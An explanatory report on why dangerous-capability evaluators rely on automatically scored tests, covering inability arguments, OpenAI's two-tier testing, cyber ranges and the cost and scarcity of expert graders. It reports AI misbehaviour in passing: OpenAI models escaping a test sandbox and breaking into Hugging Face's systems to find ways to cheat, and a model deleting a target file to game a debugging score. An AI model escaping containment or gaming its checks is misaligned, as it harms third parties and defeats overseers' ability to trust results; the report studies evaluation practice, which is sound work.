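# Why dangerous-capability assessors default to automatically gradable tasks

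## What do assessors test, and what makes a task automatically gradable?

Dangerous-capability assessors test whether an AI model could carry out, or substantially help with, a seriously harmful activity. The activities that worry them most are making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks, and running AI research largely without people. Developers test their own models before releasing them. Some also give third-party evaluators access, such as METR, a research non-profit, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body.

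*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability, however impressive, as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. Whether it does so depends largely on who is using the model. A novice who learns from it how uranium enrichment works still has no centrifuges, but a state programme that already has them might gain a good deal from the same explanation.

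Most dangerous-capability tests consist of tasks that software can score. But the feared harm usually comes at the end of a long piece of work, whose quality often only a specialist could judge. Gradability bias is the tendency to choose test tasks because they are easy to score, whether or not they best represent the danger. The damage this bias does depends on what the tests are for.

### The decision behind the tests

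OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company acts on test results. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. Two thresholds, High and Critical, carry commitments. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires the company to tighten its security and, before an external release, to add safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other areas for which the company is still developing tests, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological harm.

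OpenAI applied these rules to Astra, a forthcoming model, in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had placed Astra over the Critical threshold, which requires stronger safeguards. It now believed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. The rules may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was under way. In that breach, in July, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test escaped their isolated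 environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### The inability argument

A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards needs a reason to think the model is harmless. The simplest is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full structure of this argument, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works it through for cyberattacks. The template's version runs roughly as follows.

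1. The assessors name a threat. Here, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and does so as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
2. They choose a proxy task, an easier or safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. Here it is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag.
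3. They work hard to make the model succeed, giving it tools and tuning it on worked examples, and it still falls short of the apprentice's score.
4. They conclude that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, and that this threat is no reason to hold it back.

The last step is valid only if any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Failure at the proxy then implies inability to do the dangerous task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. It also notes that this condition fails when the model finds a route to the harm that the assessors never thought of.

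Two of the example proxies from Clymer and colleagues differ in how reliably failing them rules out a threat. For the threat that terrorists use a chatbot to develop a bioweapon, the proxy is a score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development. This proxy looks sound, because it is hard to picture a model that can talk a novice through the work but can't answer basic questions about it. For the threat that a model survives and copies itself across the internet by earning money, the proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. A model that failed to do this might still earn money elsewhere.

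Passing the quiz, however, does not establish danger, because a model can pass and still be useless in a laboratory. Once a model passes, assessors can no longer use the quiz to argue that it is incapable, so they must find a harder proxy or concede that they do not know. OpenAI made this kind of concession in its August statement about Astra.

Cheap tests were therefore good enough while models were weak. If a model cannot answer textbook questions, there is no need to pay a virologist to review its protocols. Once models pass the easy proxies, the argument has to rest on tasks that resemble the danger more closely, and software often cannot score those. Clymer and colleagues foresaw the difficulty in general terms. They rated dangerous-capability tests strong on practicality but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of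 the dangerous capabilities too.

### From answer key to laboratory

Assessors have about seven ways of scoring a model's work. The table orders them mainly by the human time needed to test one more model, from least to most.

| Method | How the score arises | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Software compares the answer with a key | The model knows a fact |
| Unit test or captured flag | Software runs the model's code, or checks for the hidden string | The model made something work |
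| Model grader with rubric | A language model applies a written list of criteria | A long answer contains the required elements |
| Expert with rubric | Specialists apply the criteria | The same, with a trained eye for plausible mistakes |
| Blind expert comparison | Specialists compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which | The model's work is as good as a professional's |
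| Uplift study | Researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not | The model adds something to what people can already do |
| Laboratory trial | Participants carry out the physical work | The help leads to a physical result |

Only the first two rows, along with tasks that return a numerical metric, are automatically gradable in the strict sense. Model graders are a borderline case because no person judges the answer, but the score depends on one language model's interpretation of another's text. In a pilot at RAND, an American research institute, the best rubric-based grader matched a small group of human graders and took several orders of magnitude less time and money, though those humans were not experts.

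Most of the expense of the tasks in the upper rows comes at the start. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods paper from AISI, observe that a question set takes a short burst of work from specialists and is then cheap to run on every later model. An uplift study can occupy its participants for weeks, and the next model needs a new study. Computing time complicates the ranking a little. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a capture-the-flag exercise. Software checked the results of five of the study's seven test sets and a model graded the other two, with no human graders involved.

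### Gradable and end-to-end are separate properties

An end-to-end task covers the whole activity of concern, while a quiz or a single exercise covers one step. Software can score some end-to-end tasks too. In cybersecurity, Goemans and colleagues note that assessors can usually convert even a complex, multi-step attack into the capture-the-flag format, where success means having the flag.

AISI built such a task, The Last Ones, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Software counts the completed steps, so even a failed attempt yields a usable number. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the task, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22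 steps across all ten, and the next best model averaged 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

This works because an intrusion changes the state of computers, and a program can read that state. A virus also either grows or does not, but a model only writes the instructions, and somebody has to do the experiment to see the result. Pencharz and colleagues stress that such a task has no single correct solution and, unlike capture-the-flag, no straightforward scoring mechanism. Grading a protocol amounts to predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

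AI research can be graded automatically only in part. Software can check whether code runs or whether a newly trained model scores better, which covers a fair amount of the daily work. An expert in the field has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the conclusion follows from the experiments. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement depends on a model's impact across all of the company's researchers, which unit tests can't measure.

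So the bias matters most in biology and AI research. An assessor who insists on software scoring can still test a whole attack in cybersecurity, but in the other two fields the same requirement leaves only quizzes and coding exercises. Training may add to the problem, since CSIS remarks that it disproportionately improves skills that are relatively easy to validate, such as coding. If that is right, scores on gradable tasks will tend to improve faster than abilities that are hard to check.

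### One capability under three methods

An assessor might test whether a model can help a non-expert recover a live virus from its genetic material, a laboratory technique with an obvious misuse.

The quickest method is to have a model grade the answers. AISI asks models to write step-by-step instructions for tasks that include recovering a respiratory virus. A grader model then marks the instructions from 0 to 10 against an expert-written rubric, and a score of 5 or more counts as feasible. The detailed results that Pencharz and colleagues published are for a related but harmless task, the genetic engineering of petunias. The grader rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, as feasible. When experts re-marked a small sample of the "feasible" answers from all the models tested, they downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the answer used a generic version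 of a component when the rubric required a specific named one. Pencharz and colleagues leave open whether that detail affects the chance of success.

An uplift study includes human participants. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol that non-experts with only the internet had. This is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have.

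CSIS compares it with a laboratory trial in which 153 participants did the physical work. The trial found that AI had no significant effect on their completion of the several stages.

The written results alone would not be firm grounds for alarm, nor would the trial alone be firm grounds for an inability argument. The three results come from different tasks, models and participants, so the scoring method cannot account for all of the difference between them. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its non-significant result among 153 people does not exclude a modest effect. Still, the pattern fits a weakness that Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Written tasks involve no trial and error, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed is likely to be a major bottleneck.

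### How an automatic score goes wrong

The petunia marks are one case of an automatic score that overstates ability. The Last Ones is another, because its network has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Scores on single exercises overstate ability more. *CyScenarioBench*, from the third-party evaluator Irregular, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Software that checks only for the right answer also cannot distinguish a solved exercise from a stolen solution. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them cheat on their test, and the break-in was better evidence of their cyber ability than the score would have been.

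Scores can also understate what a model can do. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks covers only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and the institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. It acknowledges that the cap understates models' abilities. McFadyen and colleagues found that this gap can grow with each generation of models, because newer ones make better use of large token budgets. The software around a model matters as much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a standard test. With better supporting tools, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly, so it would have been wrong to argue from the first figure that the model lacked this ability.

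These errors are not equally serious. An overstated score may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. A missed ability lets the inability argument succeed when it should have failed. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure to release could tempt evaluators to pick tasks that a model does badly on. Automatic scoring does not prevent this, because evaluators choose the tasks before any scoring begins.

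## How far do assessors rely on automatic grading?

In cybersecurity, software can score nearly all the tests that developers highlight. Biology is more mixed, with Anthropic using about as many automatic tests as tests involving experts or paid participants. At OpenAI, every model takes the automatic tests, and expert testing follows only if the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

### What the system cards contain

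Developers report their tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists at least eight tests of biological risk, four of which need people. Two of these are uplift trials, and the other two are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran one of the red-teaming exercises with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

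The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar mixture. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online digest of the card, Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial and had two experts red-team the model on chemical weapons. It also ran automated virology tests and a modelling task that compared the model with human specialists.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic singles out four cyber tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. OpenAI tested its Astra model on two of them, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (2026) reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

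| Model and area | Automatic tests | Tests that need people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, biology | 4: long-form virology, multimodal virology, creative biology, short computational biology tasks | 4: two uplift trials, expert red teaming, red teaming with CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, biology and chemistry | 3: long-form virology, virology questions, sequence-to-function modelling | 2: virology uplift trial, chemical red teaming |
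| Claude Mythos 5.1, cybersecurity | 4: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | None highlighted |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | 2: ExploitBench, ExploitGym | None highlighted |

The "automatic" column includes model graders, which probably mark the long virology answers. The computational tasks and the cyber sets are in it because of the kind of work they involve, since a program can check a computed result or a working exploit. By this count, biology and chemistry have seven automatic tests and six that need people, while cybersecurity has six automatic tests and none that need people. The ratio is rough because the cards contain further tests and some of these appear twice.

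A count also gives every test the same weight, whether it is an uplift trial that occupies twenty people for two days or a question set that runs overnight. It does not show which result settled the decision. OpenAI considers all the evidence together when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold, so one red-teamer's report could outweigh a dozen scores. The empty cells for cybersecurity therefore do not mean that no expert was involved, and OpenAI cited expert assessments when it first warned about Astra.

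The near-balance in biology may owe much to one company. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, recorded one such trial at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Some of the other six developers may have run trials since the comparison came out in July 2025.

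In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans with a detailed rubric. With groups this small, the trial could detect only very large effects. If the plans had been graded pass or fail, a rise from three successes in ten to seven in ten could still be due to chance.

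### OpenAI's two tiers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides capability tests into "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". OpenAI was still applying the framework when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026.

Scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Deep dives provide more evidence on whether the automated results are right. They can include expert red teaming, expert consultation, laboratory studies by outside organisations, and anything else requested by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

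Every model that the framework covers undergoes the full set of scalable evaluations before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group receives a report of the results and can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it has not, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If no automated test result has reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

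OpenAI says it wants a suite of automated tests that can keep up with how often it improves its models, since advances in reasoning let it do so more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* more bluntly describes the approach as running cheap tests more often than rigorous ones.

This order determines which mistakes the experts can catch. Suppose the automated tests flag 80% of the models that really are dangerous, and a deep dive recognises 95% of the dangerous models it examines. If only flagged models go on to a deep dive, the two stages together catch 76%. Better experts could raise that figure to at most 80%, because they never see the dangerous models that the automated tests missed. They can correct false alarms, but the missed models are the more serious errors for an inability argument.

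The framework provides some ways around this. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive whenever it wants more evidence, even without a flag. OpenAI can set the indicative thresholds low so that few dangerous models fall below them, though this means more deep dives. It also intends to use periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, and it treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. But its rules on measurement don't specify how often to run the periodic checks. Outside evaluators are involved only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

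Saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates safe from dangerous, also weakens the scheme. If every new model crosses every indicative threshold, the automated tier no longer distinguishes between them, and assessors have to base the decision on the deep dives. Astra already saturates ExploitBench. OpenAI has retired two automated tests of a different kind, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material, because recent models saturate them.

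A preference for the measurable also affects which dangers OpenAI tracks. To become a Tracked Category, which OpenAI tests at each covered release, a danger must be plausible, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or irremediable. It must also be measurable, which means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Software need not score these tests, so a laboratory trial would qualify. Still, dangers that nobody yet knows how to test well, such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, tend to become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without the same routine testing. Requiring measurability is defensible because a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger any precaution, but it also means that the dangers assessors understand least get the least regular attention.

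### The reasons assessors give

AISI grades answers automatically because there are so many of them. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe sets of hundreds of open-ended questions. AISI prefers these to multiple choice because a model can often find the right option by ruling out the others. The answers run to between 100 and 400 words, and AISI typically collects five for each question because a model's answers vary. A set of 300 questions would produce 1,500 answers and up to 600,000 words for each model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call expert grading of all the responses too expensive and time-consuming to be practical, so AISI uses a model grader and checks it against experts' marks on a smaller sample.

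The volume of answers is partly a choice. An expert could read one answer to each of thirty harder questions in a few days, but the test would cover much less material and the score would be less stable. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that for a full assessment, AISI would always combine question sets with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials.

In its early work, METR gave reasons of cost and accountability. In March 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, offered an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. It wanted a protocol that a small team could complete in around a month on a budget of a few million dollars, and that was suitable for public commitments. It therefore wanted rules that a developer could fix in advance and apply mostly objectively, with as few judgment calls by a small group as possible, so that an outsider could check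 the result.

The protocol reduces a model's task results to a single number. METR sorts its tasks into levels 0 to 6 by how long they would take a person, with each level four times as long as the one below. It averages the model's success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The model's "horizon" in hours is then H = 4^L / 60. METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophe.

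A time horizon like METR's is easy to compare and audit, but it can rank a more dangerous model below a less dangerous one. METR illustrates its formula with hypothetical models. One completes 70% of the day-long tasks and none of the week-long or month-long ones, and its horizon is 8.2 hours. Another completes only 40% of the day-long tasks, but also 30% of the week-long tasks and 20% of the month-long ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. The month-long level includes finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers. An attacker who can try several times would want the second model, despite its shorter horizon. The formula suits METR's purpose of following a trend and giving an early warning, but a developer using it to compare two models would also need to look at the success rates.

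The 2024 protocol still allowed tasks that software could not score, and told evaluators to follow each task's own scoring guidelines. METR's later time-horizon suite estimates the length of task that a model can complete, and METR states that all of the suite's tasks are automatically scorable. The estimates therefore apply to work that a program can check, and may not carry over to research whose quality an expert would have to judge. METR also proposed in 2024 to look for cheaper approximations of its tests and keep the full versions for the highest stakes. OpenAI adopted much the same approach a year later.

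In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw on experience at Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations for others. They think a capability threshold should correspond strongly to the threat, be reasonably convenient to measure, and be easy to resolve, so that experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. They would rather experts argue while designing the test than after the results are in. One of their examples is a model that can write code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time.

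A panel of experts with a clear threshold could meet these requirements, but software meets them more easily. Gekker and colleagues describe problems with crude scoring. Under pass/fail scoring, a model that completes 90% of a procedure correctly and fails at the last step gets the same zero as a model that understood nothing, so they recommend checkpoints along the way. They also describe a debugging test that scored a model on whether its output matched a certain file. The model deleted the file, returned nothing and received a nearly perfect score.

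### An AI agent makes the same choice

Automated test designers face the same pressure on costs. In *EvalResearchBench*, published in October, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to design tests. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. It had to produce at least 100 questions whose scores would reproduce those of 14 established benchmarks in coding, professional work and reasoning. These benchmarks test general ability and include no dangerous tasks.

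The agent that ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro chose deterministic grading, in which a program applies a fixed rule, to keep its test cheap. It wrote short coding problems and checks for particular words, numbers and formats. Some questions gave the answer away, including one that asked the model to count letters but also supplied the exact text to return. Most models scored close to the maximum in coding and professional work, so the test hardly distinguished between them. It matched the established benchmarks less well than a random sample of public questions drawn by human-written rules.

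Cheap grading did not always hurt a test this much. The agent that ran on Grok 4.7 also relied on short tasks that a program could check, and running its finished test on all the models cost $8.63. Claude Fable 5.1's test cost $109.41, including $33.97 for a model to grade professional tasks against rubrics. Grok's test put pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for Fable's, and this was the highest rate of any test.

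A release decision, though, depends less on how models rank than on how capable each one is. Three of the strongest models all scored 100% on Grok's questions about professional work, but between 71% and 82% on Fable's. An assessor with only Grok's test could not tell how much room for improvement remained. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent only once, so their results are weak evidence about which agent designs better tests, but they show that a cheap test can rank models well and still fail to measure how capable they are.

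### What expert tests add

Tests that need people can still show differences between models when automatic ones cannot. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (2025) reported that red teaming was slower and more expensive than benchmarks but still showed improvements. Lab-Bench, a set of biology questions that OpenAI was using, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in lab instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops safety tests, predicted that arguments that models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities would fail within a year.

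The Mythos Preview card allows a more direct comparison between automated virology tasks and an uplift trial. Anthropic's models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on the automated long-form tasks, which left little room to tell them apart. On a separate set of virology questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, about level with earlier models or slightly above them. The uplift trial showed a clearer change, with participants averaging 6.6 critical failures when using Opus 4.6 and 4.3 when using Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those with the most capable set-up of Mythos Preview.

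The trial also suggests less remaining danger than near-perfect marks on the long-form tasks would. If a critical failure is an error that would stop the protocol from working, the typical participant was still some way from success, even with Anthropic's newest model.

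## What does expert judging cost, and who can do it?

Running an automatic test is usually a small part of its cost. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), from a third-party evaluator, put it at often only about 10% of the total effort and expense of an evaluation. Expert judging, by contrast, costs about as much for the tenth model as for the first, because people have to read every new answer. The bill for one model is:

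cost = tasks × attempts per task × graders × hours per grading × hourly rate

Suppose an assessor gives a model 20 long tasks, such as writing a plan for growing a virus. The model tries each one five times, and three experts grade every attempt, because one expert may miss a mistake. If each grading takes four hours, the experts work 20 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 hours. At $150 an hour, they cost $180,000, or $1,800 for each of the 100 attempts. A developer that tested five models a year this way would spend $900,000.

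Rerunning an automatic test costs little beyond the computing. In *HGM-Dual* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan trips and shopping, 1,000 test cases could cost hundreds of dollars in model fees, or less than a dollar a case. Long tasks cost more. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked models to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour attempt at one paper by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400, so one pass through all the papers cost about $8,000. Assessors pay for the model's running time whoever does the grading, so expert judging is an additional cost.

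Some automatic tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. A client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, and to build it responsibly he would have had to buy zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty tasks with a different flaw in each would cost $1 million to $2 million, several times the price of the expert grading above. The assessor could reuse the flaws on later models until somebody fixed them, but would have to pay the experts again each time.

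### Hours per grading

Four hours is a reasonable guess for grading a long written plan, but research takes much longer to grade. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. Their rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria, or about 416 per paper, which they split until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, grading one attempt would take 104 hours. A model grader graded an attempt for about $66.

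The team ran most of its models three times on each paper, or 60 attempts per model. If one expert spent 20 hours grading each attempt, the total would again be 1,200 hours, while the model grader would cost just under $4,000 for all 60. Starace and colleagues concluded that the test was impractical without automatic grading. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a grader for laboratory protocols at RAND for a similar reason. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, they write that evaluation by specialists is often costly and slow.

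Grading short answers also takes a lot of expert time. At ten minutes per answer, one expert would need 250 hours to grade the 1,500 answers in a question set the size of AISI's, and three experts who each graded every answer would need 750 hours in total.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts | Graders | Hours each | Total hours | Cost at $90 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
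| Long-form example | 20 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1,200 | $108,000 | $180,000 |
| Same tasks, fewer attempts and graders | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 160 | $14,400 | $24,000 |
| Question set on AISI's scale | 300 | 5 | 3 | 1/6 | 750 | $67,500 | $112,500 |
| PaperBench with one expert per attempt | 20 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 1,200 | $108,000 | $180,000 |

The second row shows how quickly the bill falls when an assessor reduces two terms. But a model that writes a workable plan one time in five has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts and only a 20% chance in a single attempt, so an assessor who pays for one attempt will usually miss the ability.

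An assessor could instead run the expensive study on some models and estimate the results for the rest. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, an MIT position paper, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that large human studies can take months to plan, run and analyse. They propose a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap benchmarks. Human trials would then serve as spot checks, and as a follow-up whenever the predicted uplift crossed a preset threshold.

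Fitting the regression would require past uplift studies, and there are few of them. The paper's review lists nine published results on harmful tasks, four of them without a sample size. The largest study had 100 participants, and the tasks ranged from planning a biological attack to solving a cybersecurity challenge. A saturated benchmark also could not predict which of two new models would help an attacker more.

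### What experts charge

The $150 hourly rate in the example is at the top of a published range. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, tracks job advertisements on the platforms that supply AI companies with human workers. It put the median rate for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. The median was $50 on Mercor, one of the largest platforms, and $150 on AfterQuery. At the Mercor rate, the 1,200 hours would cost $60,000.

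Other specialists can earn a good deal more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gave advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* reported that Mercor's listings included $200 an hour for physicists and $60 to $80 for biology PhDs with wet-lab experience, meaning hands-on work with living material and chemicals. The wet-lab biologists probably come closest to having the skill needed to judge a virus protocol, and they are the cheapest of these specialists. At their rate, the 1,200 hours would cost $72,000 to $96,000.

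These are the sums experts receive, and the platform's customers pay more. Mercor says it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Its gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, according to the Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. The two figures date from different months, but they suggest that customers pay roughly a third more than the experts get. At the same markup, the $180,000 example would cost the customer nearly $250,000.

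The price of a red-teaming exercise is harder to establish. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many exercises take place in private and that developers publish only short summaries with little detail on method. An outsider can only estimate the price from hourly rates. Two chemists who each probed a model for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $24,000 before any markup. Red teaming is cheaper than the 1,200 hours of grading because the experts follow whatever looks promising and don't have to mark every answer three times. But it produces a report without a score that the developer can compare with the previous model's.

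### The pool of qualified graders

The formula holds only if the assessor can find qualified graders. This is harder than the platforms' headcounts suggest, because most of the people they count could not find the mistake in a protocol for recovering a virus. Mercor claims more than five million experts on its website, but a more useful number is the roughly 30,000 professionals who work on the platform each week, according to an excerpt from The Verge on beSpacific. The same excerpt reports that Scale AI, a rival, claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

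Even where plenty of people have the right training, few may be good at judging. Starace and colleagues needed people who understood machine-learning papers, a fairly common skill, and still found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. The difficulty grows as models improve. An expert who set tasks for OpenAI's models told The Information that he could once write three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. According to Dagens PS, ChatGPT took half an hour to solve problems that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, had expected to remain unsolved for two years.

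Writing a question a model can't answer is harder than judging the model's answer, so these anecdotes exaggerate how fast the pool of graders is shrinking. The difference is greatest in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof line by line. A biologist grading a laboratory protocol can't check it that way and has to rely on having seen similar experiments fail. Once a model's protocols are better than those of an ordinary PhD, the useful graders are the few people who have done that particular work for years.

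Many of those people may not be allowed to see the answers. In the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, even if a private person works it out, so only people with a government clearance could properly grade a model's attempt at it. Biology has fewer formal barriers, but a working protocol for a dangerous virus is an information hazard, meaning that the knowledge could do harm if it spread. Assessors often test a version of the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, so the grader reads the text that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

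This makes the ordinary expert platforms a poor fit. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor recruits contractors through AI-conducted video interviews and tracks their time with software. The company has caught some of them using AI to critique AI output. In a legal or medical project this only spoils the grade, but a contractor who pasted a bioweapon protocol into a public chatbot would also have leaked it.

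Assessors can reduce the need for cleared experts by using harmless tasks as proxies. AISI used petunias, which any plant biologist may read about, so many more people can grade the answers. The assessor then has to show that skill with petunias predicts skill with viruses. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating every task on features such as the expertise and materials it requires, and trusting a proxy if it predicts results on tasks with similar features. They would first test this on pairs of tasks that are safe enough to measure. Applying the findings to dangerous tasks would still be an extrapolation, and confirming it would require the cleared experts whom the proxy was supposed to replace.

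Requiring judges to be independent of the developers narrows the field further. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Pay may put the same pressure on individual experts. Dagens PS quotes a doctor who earns as much per hour from Mercor as from medicine and could double his income by doing the work full-time. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, so a doctor in that position has a reason not to annoy them with a harsh verdict, even if nobody asks him to be lenient.

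Experts who help train a model have a second conflict. Their marks teach the model which answers specialists approve of. If the same experts later judge whether its work is dangerous or merely plausible, they will be reading answers shaped to please them, and may be the least likely to notice errors.

In AI research, the shortage of independent experts is probably the tightest limit. Security clearance matters less there, and universities have many people who can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Starace and colleagues hired machine-learning PhDs from eight universities to attempt some of the replications. But judging whether a model would speed up work at a leading developer requires knowing how that developer works and what it has already tried. Most people who know this work for that developer or a competitor.

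These limits multiply like the terms of the cost formula. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people could judge a virus-recovery protocol, one in five of them could be trusted with a dangerous one, and half of those had no financial tie to a developer, 100 people would be left. If each gave 5% of a working year of 1,800 hours, they would supply 9,000 hours, enough for seven assessments like the one in the example. Higher pay might persuade them to give 10% of their time, which would double the number of assessments. But it would not increase the number of people who could be trusted with a dangerous protocol, and if developers paid, fewer people would be independent.

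### The experts that AI companies already pay

AI companies buy a lot of expert judgment to train their models. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes how specialists at Mercor agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade a model's responses. The grades are then used to train the model. Grading a dangerous-capability test involves the same work. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Gold that the industry was worth at least $17 billion.

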